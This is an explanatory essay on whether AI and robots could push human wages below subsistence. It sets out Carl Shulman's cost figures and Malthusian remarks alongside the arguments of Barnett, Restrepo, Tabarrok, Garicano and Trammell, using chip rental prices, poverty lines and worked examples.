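# Could AI push human wages below subsistence? Carl Shulman's argument and the replies

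## What Shulman said about wages and the cost of human upkeep

Most adults live by selling their work. When machines have taken over particular jobs, people have moved to other jobs, and pay has generally risen along with output. Some writers on artificial intelligence think this pattern could end. If machines could do every job for less than it costs to keep a person alive, a person competing with them might not earn enough to eat. A subsistence wage just covers the food, shelter and other upkeep a person needs to stay alive. The dispute is over whether human pay could fall below that level, and whether it would matter if people had other income.

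Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI and robots that can do every job a human can do. They run on compute, meaning chips and the electricity that powers them, measured by how much calculation they deliver.

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who trained in philosophy and law, supplied much of the reasoning behind the argument that AI could push wages below subsistence. His fullest public account of an economy after AGI is *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the first half of episode #191 of the podcast from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, released in June 2024. Rob Wiblin interviewed him. Shulman gave a set of cost figures and made several remarks about prices and incomes, some of which seem at first to contradict each other. He did not forecast there that wages would fall below subsistence, a claim that Matthew Barnett and others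 later argued for explicitly.

In textbook economics, the wage in a competitive market settles at labor's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of work. Suppose an extra hour of a baker's time brings a bakery $25 after paying for flour and power. At a wage of $20, the owner and rival bakeries gain by hiring more hours, so they bid the wage up. At $30, the owner cuts hours. If a robot can do the same work for $1 an hour, the owner will rent robots until one more hour of baking brings in only $1, and will not pay a human more than that for the same hour.

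### Twenty watts and a $30,000 chip

Shulman starts from the fact that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. He reasons that, since brains and bodies exist, computers and robots at least as efficient must be physically possible. He then asks what the economy would look like if engineers built them.

Using 20 watts for an hour takes 0.02 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs 0.3 cents at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The cost would reach one cent at 50 cents per kilowatt-hour. Wiblin, not Shulman, gave the "less than one cent" figure in the interview, and he immediately added that somebody also has to pay for the computers.

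The computers cost more than the electricity. Shulman's example is Nvidia's H100, a chip that then cost around $30,000. He thinks its processing power is close to a brain's, though it has less memory. A skilled worker on $100 an hour earns the price of one in 300 hours. An AI needs no sleep or holidays and can work all 8,760 hours in a year, so it would work 300 hours in twelve and a half days. If the chip lasts four years running continuously (an assumption made here, not his), its price comes to about 86 cents an hour, hundreds of times the cost of 20 watts of electricity. An H100 also draws several hundred watts, so present hardware is far from the efficiency in the premise.

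How far the price of AI work falls therefore depends on the price of chips. A year earlier, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked about a world in which chip designs stop improving. Shulman answered that very long production runs might then cut the purchase cost by another factor of ten, while the energy cost of running each chip would remain. Energy was then somewhere between 1% and 10% of the total cost, and rising. But he told 80,000 Hours that a rush to build chips would temporarily make them more expensive. TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. A company trying to recover the cost of its factories in one year instead of many would have to charge much more. So AI work would start out costing far more than a cent an hour and might gradually fall towards the cost of power.

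Human upkeep can also be expressed as an hourly cost, again as an illustration. A body running at 100 watts uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories, about what an adult eats. That much electricity would cost 36 cents, but a person has to buy the energy as food, including on days off, and must also pay for shelter. If total upkeep is $10 a day, far below the cost of living in a rich country, someone who works eight hours every day must earn $1.25 an hour to cover it. At 86 cents an hour, the chip is already cheaper, provided that one chip with the right software replaces one worker. Shulman does not make this hourly comparison in his interview with Wiblin.

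He used his figures instead to show how much cognitive work the world could have. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of that would give each person around a million watts, enough for 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI or 10,000 human-sized robots. At $100 an hour, one AI working around the clock does close to a million dollars' worth of work a year, and he rounded the total for 50,000 of them up to more than $50 billion (multiplication gives about $44 billion). He specified that this was "at today's prices". Nobody could sell that much legal advice at those prices, and when Wiblin asked what people would spend their money on, Shulman discussed how prices would change.

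### Lawyers and toast

He answered that some things would become cheap much faster than others. If energy becomes a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful while cognitive labor becomes millions of times more plentiful, then an hour of a lawyer's, doctor's or therapist's time must fall in price relative to a piece of toast, which stands in for goods that take energy and land to make. He put the fall at tens or hundreds of thousands of times, or more. As a rough illustration, if cognitive labor increases a millionfold and energy a hundredfold, cognitive labor becomes ten thousand times more abundant relative to energy.

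Suppose, to use invented prices, that a lawyer costs $300 an hour and a slice of toast costs 30 cents. An hour of legal work then buys 1,000 slices. If the price of legal work relative to toast fell 10,000-fold, the same hour would buy a tenth of a slice. A day's food is 25 slices at about 80 kilocalories each, so a person who could sell only legal advice would have to work 250 hours to buy it.

Shulman made this remark to explain what rich consumers would buy, though people have understandably read it as a forecast about wages, since the pay it describes is too low to live on. He expected rich consumers' spending to shift towards the things whose supply would grow least, such as housing and medicine, and thought that even those would become much more plentiful than they are now.

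### The $500,000 wage

Later in the same conversation, Shulman considered a future with high wages. Wiblin had asked whether people without savings would become an underclass once AI did everything better and more cheaply. Shulman said he was not worried, because governments could redistribute part of a vastly larger output. He supposed that wages might rise so much that a typical person could earn $500,000 a year by working, but said voters would still press for a share of the revenue from land and natural resources, which could bring the same person $100 million.

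Over a 2,000-hour year, $500,000 is $250 an hour, enough to buy about 830 slices of toast at 30 cents each, compared with the tenth of a slice the lawyer above ended up with.

The two remarks are compatible because one is about the price of a service that AI supplies, and the other is about the wage of a person who is free to do other work. An example that Shulman used to make another point shows the difference. Offices once employed people as "computers" to do arithmetic by hand, and machines now do the work of millions of them for next to nothing. The price of an hour's worth of arithmetic collapsed, but the pay of the sort of people who used to do it did not, because they went into other jobs.

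This shows only that he did not contradict himself, not that the $500,000 job would exist. The human computers could move to other work because machines could do little besides arithmetic, whereas Shulman assumes AI that can do all the jobs. He never says what the well-paid person would be doing, and elsewhere in the interview he doubts that a taste for human service, such as human nannies, would keep many people in work. He introduces the figure with "maybe if", having just allowed for "mass unemployment", or for wages that would be "pathetic by comparison" with what redistribution could provide. His argument about voters works in any of these cases, since it requires only that the resource share be much larger than the wage. The $500,000 is better read as a number chosen to make that contrast than as an estimate of future pay.

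### People as hands

Shulman was much more specific about one period in which human work would gain value. In the 2023 interview with Patel, he assumed that AI would master thinking before there were many robots for it to control, so brainpower would be abundant and hands scarce. Factories were making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, and some of the better ones cost around $50,000. Meanwhile, billions of people had hands that they barely used at work. Even in factories, he said, much of what employers pay for is looking and deciding.

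So the AI would direct human workers. A worker with no training would wear a headset connected to a smartphone, and the AI would watch through the camera and talk the worker through each movement. Average world income was about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries earned more than $100,000. If an AI coach closed much of that gap, a low-paid worker could produce five or ten times as much. Shulman spoke more about productivity here than pay, but in a competitive market employers would bid up pay for human manual labor for as long as it was the scarce input, which would be a while.

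It would not last, because he expects those workers to build robots first. The car industry made more than 60 million vehicles a year, and the same tonnage of machinery would make about a billion human-sized robots annually. He thought the robots' combined production could overtake that of human arms and legs in less than a year, and that the robot population might then double every few months. Human labor loses its value "as hands and legs", he said, once the number of robots is approaching the human population. Fewer robots than people would be enough, because a robot working day and night puts in 168 hours a week, about as many as four people on a 40-hour week.

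He made much the same argument to 80,000 Hours in 2024. While compute is scarce, he said, its owners assign AI to jobs that pay $100 or $1,000 an hour, and people do the physical work under AI managers. As chips and robots multiply, AI and robots also take over tasks for which a human might earn only $10 an hour. If nobody could ever build good robots, he added, every worker would end up doing manual work for AI, and human labor would remain the bottleneck.

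Shulman was talking about a mature economy, not the hands phase, when he gave the $500,000 wage. In a mature economy, industry has expanded until natural resources stop it from growing further, and by his account the demand for hands has already passed.

### A basic income that sinks to AI subsistence

The word "subsistence" comes up in the 2024 interview in a passage about sharing resource revenue rather than about wages. Wiblin had asked how humans and AIs with their own interests might live together. One idea is to treat everyone alike by adding up the yearly revenue from natural resources and paying each person, human or AI, an equal share.

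Shulman said that the resources that supply one human with food, air and water could sustain many AI minds, some of them far smaller than a human one. An AI whose upkeep costs less than its share can spend the rest on running copies of itself, and each copy is then entitled to a share as well. AIs that do this make up a growing part of the population, and everyone's share shrinks until it just covers the upkeep of the cheapest AI that qualifies, which is "far below the level of human subsistence". He thought this could happen within a few years, or almost instantly.

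By Shulman's figures, ten billion people with $100 million each would share $10¹⁸ a year. If a trillion AIs were added and the total stayed the same, each share would fall to just under $1 million. With a billion trillion AIs, a number he also mentions, it would be a tenth of a cent.

Wiblin called the extreme version of this "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, the economist who held that a growing population on limited land pushes wages down to subsistence. In Malthus's account the growing population is human, so when income drops below human subsistence, the population shrinks and income stops falling. In Shulman's example the growing population consists of beings that can live on far less, so nothing stops income from falling below what a human needs.

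The income that collapses in the example is a public payment, though, and nobody works for a wage. The payment collapses because of a rule about who may claim it. Shulman did not expect anyone to adopt that rule. He said that AI advisers would warn people of the result and that people would choose something else, such as pensions or an endowment for existing humans that later governments could not tax away.

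### What he did and did not claim

Part 1 of the episode contains no forecast of wages below subsistence and no mention of horses, a comparison other writers often make. It does include a second Malthusian point, this one about humans. If people keep having enough children over thousands of years, their numbers could eventually strain even an enormously expanded supply of resources, though Shulman said this was not a short-term concern.

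His other interviews and papers do not contain the missing forecast either. Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, covers politics and the uses of AI advice but not wages. He comes closest to giving a view on living standards in his closing remark to 80,000 Hours, that things will more likely than not turn out well, in a society where everyone can enjoy a prosperous life. The second of his 2023 conversations with Patel ends with a quick-fire segment whose title includes the phrase "Malthusian long run", but that only names a topic and is not evidence of a prediction about pay. Shulman has also written two papers on AI minds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He describes one of them, *Sharing the world with digital minds*, as addressing the problem behind the sinking basic income, which is that humans are expensive to keep and need some lasting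 favoritism to meet their basic needs alongside AIs.

Shulman came closest to an argument about wages while discussing growth theory with 80,000 Hours. Standard models, he said, treat the supply of labor as roughly fixed in the short run, while investors can always add more machines. With AGI, investors can add labor too, and they will keep adding it until its marginal return is too low to justify paying for another unit. The earlier example of the bakery's robot shows the same process on a smaller scale. If an hour of human work and an hour of AI work are interchangeable, the human wage has to fall with the return on AI labor. Shulman was explaining to skeptical economists why growth would speed up, and he did not say what a human worker would earn.

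## The case that wages fall below subsistence

AGI would cap pay for every kind of work, just as the $1 robot capped what the bakery would pay a human baker. Whether that cap can fall below the cost of food and shelter depends on how cheap compute becomes. The strongest reason to expect it to fall that far is Malthus's point that an economy can keep adding workers while the amount of land they depend on stays fixed.

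### What the compute could earn elsewhere

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) modeled the ceiling on wages in *We Won't be Missed*. His model economy consists of many kinds of work, each of which can be done by people or compute. He defines AGI to mean that a finite amount of compute can match a person at every kind of work, though that amount may be huge. For example, making up for a therapist's human touch might take a great deal of extra compute. The supply of compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

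Suppose that matching an accountant takes 20 chips, and that each chip could otherwise earn $3 an hour designing drugs (both numbers are invented). An accountant who does the books frees 20 chips for drug design, which is worth $60 an hour. Employers will bid up to $60 for the accountant, and at $61 they will use the chips instead. Restrepo's main result is that wages converge to this value as compute grows:

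wage = compute needed to match the worker × what a unit of compute would produce elsewhere

Someone who can do several jobs ends up in the one that saves the most compute. Some work, such as crafts or live performance, may also continue to be done only by people, if the economy can keep growing without more of it. Pay in those jobs settles below the ceiling, because employers would automate them if pay reached it.

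The formula leaves out the cost of making the chips because once a chip exists, that money is spent, and the owner only has to choose between this job and the next best one. For example, 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the rent for Nvidia's H100 rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour in September 2026, apparently because companies that could not get newer chips were falling back on it. The H100 came out in 2022, and aging chips normally lose value. The cost of making the existing H100s had not changed, but a person competing with them could have charged 22% more. High rents also encourage manufacturers to build more chips, so over the years rents should fall towards the cost of making and running one, unless something else needed for chips runs short.

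In Restrepo's model, total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI, because a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, organize production in the old way and earn their old pay. Labor's share of income still shrinks towards zero, because nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

Individual workers' wages can still fall sharply. A surgeon might earn $300 an hour because no machine can perform surgery. If a new program lets ten chips do the same work, and each chip could earn $3 an hour elsewhere, the surgeon's pay would drop to $30 an hour. Someone whose best skill takes only a hundredth of a chip to match would get 3 cents an hour.

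The guarantee also holds only if people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the AI-free zone need land and energy to grow food and to build and heat their homes, and they must outbid AI companies for both. Restrepo acknowledges that his logic "breaks down" if land and energy are scarce too, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

### A chip against three dollars a day

Comparing the ceiling with subsistence requires an estimate of what it costs to keep a person alive. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 per person per day in 2021 international dollars, roughly what $3 bought in the United States in 2021. The Bank took the median of the poverty lines of 23 low-income countries, Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it. Countries typically calculate such lines from the cost of a basket of local food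 plus an allowance for other needs such as clothing and shelter. About 838 million people were living on less than $3 a day in 2022, so the line is somewhat above bare survival, though far below what anyone could live on in a rich country.

A $30,000 H100 used nonstop for five years costs $16.44 a day before electricity. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a range of $25,000 to $35,000 for a single card in July 2026, so the purchase price has held up. A skilled worker on $100 an hour costs $800 for an eight-hour day, nearly 50 times as much as the chip. But the chip costs more than five times as much as a person's upkeep at the poverty line of $3 a day. A chip working at a person's pace, day and night, gets through three eight-hour shifts a day at $5.48 each, which is less than the $10 a day assumed earlier for upkeep but still above the poverty line. So if one chip did one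 person's work at any given moment, it would undercut the skilled worker but not somebody willing to work for bare subsistence.

Rental prices give a better measure of the ceiling, because rent is what a chip can earn elsewhere. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, H100 chips rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Сизов (2026) reported in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* that the newer B200 chip's higher rent had reached $8.92 an hour by early December on one index, up from $6.38 three months before, though another index had it at $6.62.

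| Chip | Cost per hour | Cost per day | People it would keep at $3 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, bought for $30,000 and used for five years, before power | $0.68 | $16.44 | 5.5 |
| H100, rented in October 2026 | $2.74 | $65.76 | 22 |
| B200, rented in December 2026 | $8.92 | $214.08 | 71 |

The last column also shows how many people's daily work the chip must do to cost less than their upkeep. At the October rent, an H100 would have to replace 22 people. Because it runs around the clock, it works three times as many hours as a person, so it would need to work about seven times as fast. If it worked only at a person's pace, it would replace three people, and its rent would have to fall by 86%, to $9 a day. If it replaced just one, the rent would have to fall by 95%, to 12.5 cents an hour.

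Some of that fall could come quickly. At $2.74 an hour, a $30,000 chip earns back its purchase price in 15 months, before the cost of power and the building that houses it, which suggests that much of the rent reflects scarcity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers in late 2026, so the shortage may already be easing in parts of the market. The cost of electricity is harder to reduce. The version of the H100 that uses the most power draws up to 700 watts, which comes to $2.52 a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chip were free, powering it would cost almost as much as supporting a person at the poverty line. For wages to fall well below that line, chips would have to become more efficient or each do the work of many people.

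For some work, chips already cost less than the $3 a day a person needs to subsist. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost of running freely downloadable models on rented hardware at 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens when the chips are fully used. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so $3 buys somewhere between 6 and 19 million words. No human writer could match that price and earn enough to eat. But someone who can write can usually do other things too, and in Restrepo's model people earn their living from whichever task saves the most compute. Wages fall below $3 a day only when the compute to replace a person costs less than that for everything the person can do. For manual work, that cost includes the robot.

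### Malthus with a growing population of machines

The price calculations do not establish whether compute will ever become that cheap. Malthusian wage theory gives a reason to think wages could keep falling even after the chip industry matures.

Malthus set out the mechanism in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He imagined a country with just enough food for everyone to live easily. The population grows before the harvest does, so the food that used to support seven million people has to support seven and a half or eight million. Laborers now outnumber jobs, so wages fall while food prices rise. The poor put off marriage and struggle to bring up children, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labor encourages farmers to plow new ground and manure the old. Eventually there is enough food again for laborers to live tolerably well, and the cycle starts over.

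In this theory, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because the workers who are multiplying are the same people who need the food.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a case without this protection in his work on brain emulations. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he pointed out that an emulation's owner could copy it as easily as any other software. Another copy is worth making as long as it earns more than the hardware costs to run, so competition between copies drives wages down towards that cost. If running a copy costs less than feeding a person, people who compete with it for work cannot earn enough to eat.

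Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) put machine workers into a standard growth model. In the model, computers raise wages by making people more productive in the jobs they still do, and lower wages by taking over other jobs. While computers do only a few jobs, the first effect is larger and wages rise. Once they do most jobs, the second can be larger, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computers. In his later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), brain emulations work for little more than their own upkeep and humans live mainly on what they own.

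### Barnett's fixed supply of land

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, builds his case on a common formula for how an economy turns inputs into output, known as a Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labor, capital and land doubles output. Barnett justifies this by imagining a second Earth, identical to the first in every worker, machine and field, which would produce the same amount. But he treats land as a fixed factor, an input whose supply investment cannot increase, and uses it to represent any other essential input that cannot be expanded.

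Because AGI can do any job, Barnett counts each new AI worker as an addition to L. The wage is the marginal product of labor, which in this formula is aY/L, a constant fraction of output per worker. Suppose the exponents are 0.5 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.2 for land (Barnett gives no values). If labor and capital both grow 100-fold, output grows by a factor of 100^0.8, or about 40. Output per worker therefore falls to about 40% of its original level, and the wage falls by about 60%. Technology would have to improve about 2.5-fold to keep the wage from falling.

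Without land in the formula, the same growth would leave wages where they started. Barnett and Restrepo both assume that machines can do all the work, but their real disagreement is over land. In Restrepo's main model, only people and compute are scarce, so a bigger economy is a larger copy of a smaller one.

A 60% cut, from $100 a day to $40 for example, would still leave most workers in rich countries far from starvation. With these exponents and no new technology, labor and capital would have to grow about 40 million-fold to reduce the $100 wage to $3. A wage of $10 a day would fall to $3 after growth of only about 400-fold.

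The formula measures wages in units of general output, but workers need food in particular. In the 100-fold example, rent on land rises 40-fold while wages fall by 60%, so an hour of work pays for a hundredth as much land as before. Food prices would rise less than rent, because producing food takes more than land, but wages measured in food could still fall much further than wages measured in output.

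Barnett suggests this might happen because owners can use many of the resources that make up farmland to run computers instead. With enough AIs bidding for those resources, food becomes expensive, and a person's work may no longer pay for a day's meals. A rough comparison of crops and solar panels shows how strong the bidding could be. Crops store about 1% of the sunlight falling on a field as food energy, and often less, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity. A field that supplies one person with 100 watts of food could therefore supply around 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run nearly three H100s, or 100 AIs as energy-efficient as a human brain. If those AIs earn more than the farmer can, the landowner will rent the field to them.

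The workforce would keep growing as long as another AI could earn enough to cover its energy, so hunger would not push wages back up as it does in Malthus. Barnett argues that even an AI no more efficient than a human body could get more work out of the same energy, since humans get tired, lose concentration and forget things. An AI running on 20 watts, which Shulman takes as physically possible, would use about 7 cents' worth of electricity a day at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so wages could fall well below $3 before it stopped being worth running. Scarce land would make electricity more expensive too, but the AI would still need much less of everything than a person does.

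### When the fall might come

Barnett sees two ways for wages to fall. One could happen soon after AGI arrives, because AI workers can multiply as fast as factories make the hardware, while other capital takes longer to build. He points out that doubling the US railroad network would take enormous effort and many permits, whereas the world's supply of compute doubles every few years. If labor grew 100-fold while capital and land stayed the same, wages in the earlier wage example would fall by 90%, and technology would have to improve tenfold to make up for it.

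He calls this version of the argument "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AI would not leave everything else unchanged. It could speed up construction and do research. Wages rose after the Industrial Revolution because innovation outpaced population growth, and AI researchers might speed up innovation again. On the figures above, technology has to improve only 2.5-fold for every 100-fold increase in labor and capital together to keep wages level, and any larger improvement raises them. Barnett thinks this could continue for many years after AGI comes into wide use.

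Shulman argues that technological progress must eventually slow to almost nothing, while the number of AIs can still grow. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output from the same inputs by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each new AI would add to the pressure on land and energy without innovation to offset it. Wages would then fall as they did in farming societies before the Industrial Revolution, except that the floor would be the cost of maintaining an AI instead of human subsistence.

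The compounding calculation is good evidence that innovation has limits, but little evidence of when it would reach them. Barnett himself thinks technology is still far from its limits. Wages could fall below subsistence this century by the long-run route only if AI sped up research enough to bring most of the possible improvements within decades, and the number of AIs kept growing afterwards. The short-run route could be much faster, but it requires roads, factories and technology all to lag behind the supply of AI workers.

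Barnett puts the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. He presents both numbers as guesses, since the production function contains no dates and can't generate them. He also allows for some things the function leaves out, including laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to govern or manage. The 20-year figure is "somewhat low", he says, because he tentatively hopes that new technology will keep human work valuable for a while after AGI.

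## The horse comparison and the case that wages hold up

Horses are the usual example of workers that machines made too expensive to feed. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, puts the US horse population at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million at its peak in 1920. By 1950 it had fallen about 70% from the peak, and by 1960 about 85%. (Albrecht's own figure for 1960, roughly 3 million, covers only horses and mules on farms and implies a fall of nearly 90%.)

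For most of the 19th century, new machines increased the demand for horses. In early 1830, 29 stagecoaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester every day. The railway opened later that year, and by 1833 only one coach still ran. But horses were still needed to carry passengers and freight to and from the stations. This local haulage grew with rail traffic, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

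It took engineers decades to build trucks and tractors that could do the local work too. The tractors of the 1900s were too big and clumsy to weed between rows of crops, and a general-purpose model that could do so only arrived in 1924. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and some of the farmer's time, and it ate even on days when there was no work, while an idle tractor burned no fuel. Suppose, with invented prices, that hay costs 40 cents a day, everything else costs another 40 cents, and the horse's work saves $1 worth of tractor time. If the price of hay falls by half, upkeep drops to 60 cents. If the price of tractor time also falls by half, the horse's work is worth only 50 cents, and the farmer loses money by keeping it, even though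 it can plow as much as before.

### Gains from trade on $1.50 a day

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, which means being the producer who gives up least to make a good, even if others make it better. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something. Barnett accepts that people would still have one after AGI, but he points out that this guarantees only that they gain from trade, not that they gain enough to buy food.

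Suppose an AI running on one chip can draft 300 contracts or teach 30 lessons a day, while a person can draft 6 contracts or teach 3 lessons. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 contracts for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only 2. Both sides therefore gain if the person teaches and the AI's owner pays them the value of 8 contracts per lesson.

If a contract sells for 5 cents, the person earns $1.20 for three lessons, four times what they would earn by drafting six contracts. The owner gets lessons that would otherwise have taken $1.50 worth of the chip's time. Even if rival owners bid the pay up to $1.50, it would be half of the World Bank's $3-a-day poverty line.

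If a contract sells for 20 cents and nothing else changes, the same three lessons pay $4.80, or $6 if rivals bid, and the person can afford to eat. The person and the AI have the same abilities as before, but the chip now earns $60 a day instead of $15. Both amounts are realistic, since a $30,000 H100 costs about $16 a day over five years and rented for about $66 a day in October 2026. The person replaces a tenth of a chip, so they can earn at most a tenth of its rent, and they can reach $3 a day only if the chip rents for at least $30 a day.

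Luis Garicano's *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025) models what would keep compute scarce in an economy with a stock of problems worth solving. If there are more problems than the compute can handle, a person who solves one frees compute for another and gets paid for it. If there is more compute than the problems require, and AI can work without people, some chips sit idle and the rent on compute falls to zero. People who know less than the AI then lose their jobs, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems.

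Firms can create more problems for AI to work on by turning a vague need into a task with clear instructions, the right data and a way to check the result. Suppose an AI's attempt at such a task is worth 80 cents on average, and setting the task up costs 30 cents. Firms will add tasks until they have used up the spare compute, and competition for compute will then raise the chip owner's rent to 50 cents per task. If setup costs 90 cents, firms won't add tasks, and the rent stays at zero.

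Garicano concludes that AI will displace humans as engines displaced horses only if AI can work alone, compute outgrows the supply of problems, and new problems are expensive to set up. He thinks radiology shows how much the first condition matters. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record highs. Hospitals still need them to deal with unusual cases and take legal responsibility.

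His result guarantees wages above zero, but not above $3 a day. He also takes the amount of compute as given. If chipmakers keep adding capacity for as long as rents exceed their costs, compute could stay scarce enough to have a price, but that price could be too low for a person competing with it to earn a living.

### Imperfect substitutes

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies to Barnett that people differ from horses in ways that should protect their pay. One difference is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning they could replace them at nearly the same rate in every use, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Tabarrok says engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, whereas an AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. An extra human economist would then free AIs to write software,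 so people would produce more as the number of AIs grew.

Even people are imperfect substitutes for one another. Tabarrok cites estimates that the elasticity of substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled workers is just under 2, so when one group's relative pay rises by 1%, employers cut their hiring of that group relative to the other by a little under 2%. The elasticity would be infinite if the two groups were perfect substitutes. Tabarrok argues that if a graduate cannot perfectly replace a non-graduate, an AI is unlikely to perfectly replace either.

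The history of the tractor does not fit this account very well. Engines could pull a plow long before they could weed a row of corn, and horses, unlike engines, could heal, reproduce and find their own way home. Horses still lost most of their work as engineers overcame the engines' most important limitations.

Uneven AI ability also gives human wages little protection if AIs are cheap to add. If an AI that does the work of two economists costs $1 a day, nobody will pay an economist more than 50 cents a day, however many engineers the same AI could replace. Comparative advantage examples usually fix the number of workers, so using an AI to teach a lesson means taking it away from other work, such as drafting a contract. But raising and educating a person takes about 20 years, while copying an AI takes minutes once there is a chip to run it on. An owner who needs more lessons can add a chip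 and leave the other AIs where they are. This objection is weaker when chips are scarce, so high chip rents currently help the human teacher.

Tabarrok concedes that producing more does not guarantee earning more, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. He also worries that AI could stop getting smarter while robots improve. In that case, fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence could take many jobs without adding much to technology or incomes.

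*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well AI can replace people now. It tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including building designs, games and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the same instructions and files as the professionals, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991.

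By July 2026 the top score was 16.1% (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for the company's previous Fable model and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 2025 results were as uneven as Tabarrok would expect. Agents did well on some audio editing, image and writing projects, but a common failure was delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months suggests such gaps may not last long.

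The index leaves out physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client (such as tutoring), and jobs done in a team (such as project management). Mazeika and colleagues note that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the excluded work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The success rate also does not account for what the AI costs to run, so it does not show how much a freelancer could still charge.

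### Tools, land and returns to scale

Tabarrok also points out that horses, unlike people, cannot drive tractors. Farmers still earn a living though food has become much cheaper, because machines let each farmer produce far more. He expects AI to speed up the invention of such machines and lead investors to build more of them, which would raise human productivity again.

But people would have to compete with AI for those machines, so having better technology than horses does not by itself determine what people can earn. Suppose a worker with $20,000 worth of tools produces $30,000 a year. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, the tools must bring in $1,000, ignoring wear, which leaves $29,000 for the worker. If fully automated factories return 100% a year, the tools must bring in $20,000, and the worker gets $10,000. At 150% nothing is left, and the worker would have to manage with fewer tools.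 New inventions could make up for this by raising the worker's output, and returns might fall again as investors built more factories.

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, thinks the most straightforward models imply rising wages even when machines can do everything people can. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he argues that human bodies will work as well as they ever did, and that people can gain from trading with robots unless the robots are better at every task by the same proportion. He compares humans in a world of robots to Italians, whose wages are higher because they can trade with the rest of the world, even though the rest of the world's total income is far larger than theirs.

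A simple formula shows how wages can rise while labor's share of income collapses:

output = (√machines + √people)²

The elasticity of substitution here is 2, close to the figure Tabarrok cites for high- and low-skilled workers. If the number of people stays at 1 and each worker earns their marginal product, more machines have the following effect:

| Machines | Output | Wage | Labor's share of income |
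|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

If machines and people are instead perfect substitutes, so that output is machines plus people, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are. Perfect substitution alone therefore does not reduce wages in this model. Barnett's long-run fall in wages also requires decreasing returns to scale, where doubling both labor and capital less than doubles output because something else, such as land, is fixed.

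The disagreement is therefore largely about how much fixed factors matter. Tabarrok accepts that wages could stay lower if, for example, the best factory sites were already taken. But he points out that wages rose over the past few centuries even as the human workforce grew enormously. Those extra workers were much closer substitutes for existing workers than he expects AIs to be.

In Barnett's formula, the exponent on land equals the share of income that goes to landowners. In the earlier example, the exponent was 0.2, and a 100-fold increase in labor and capital cut wages by 60%. With an exponent of 0.05, the same growth would cut them by only 21%, which a modest improvement in technology could offset. Trammell notes that mining makes up 1.2% of US output. That figure leaves out farmland and building plots, so it covers only part of what the economy pays for natural resources, but it suggests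 that they are not yet much of a constraint.

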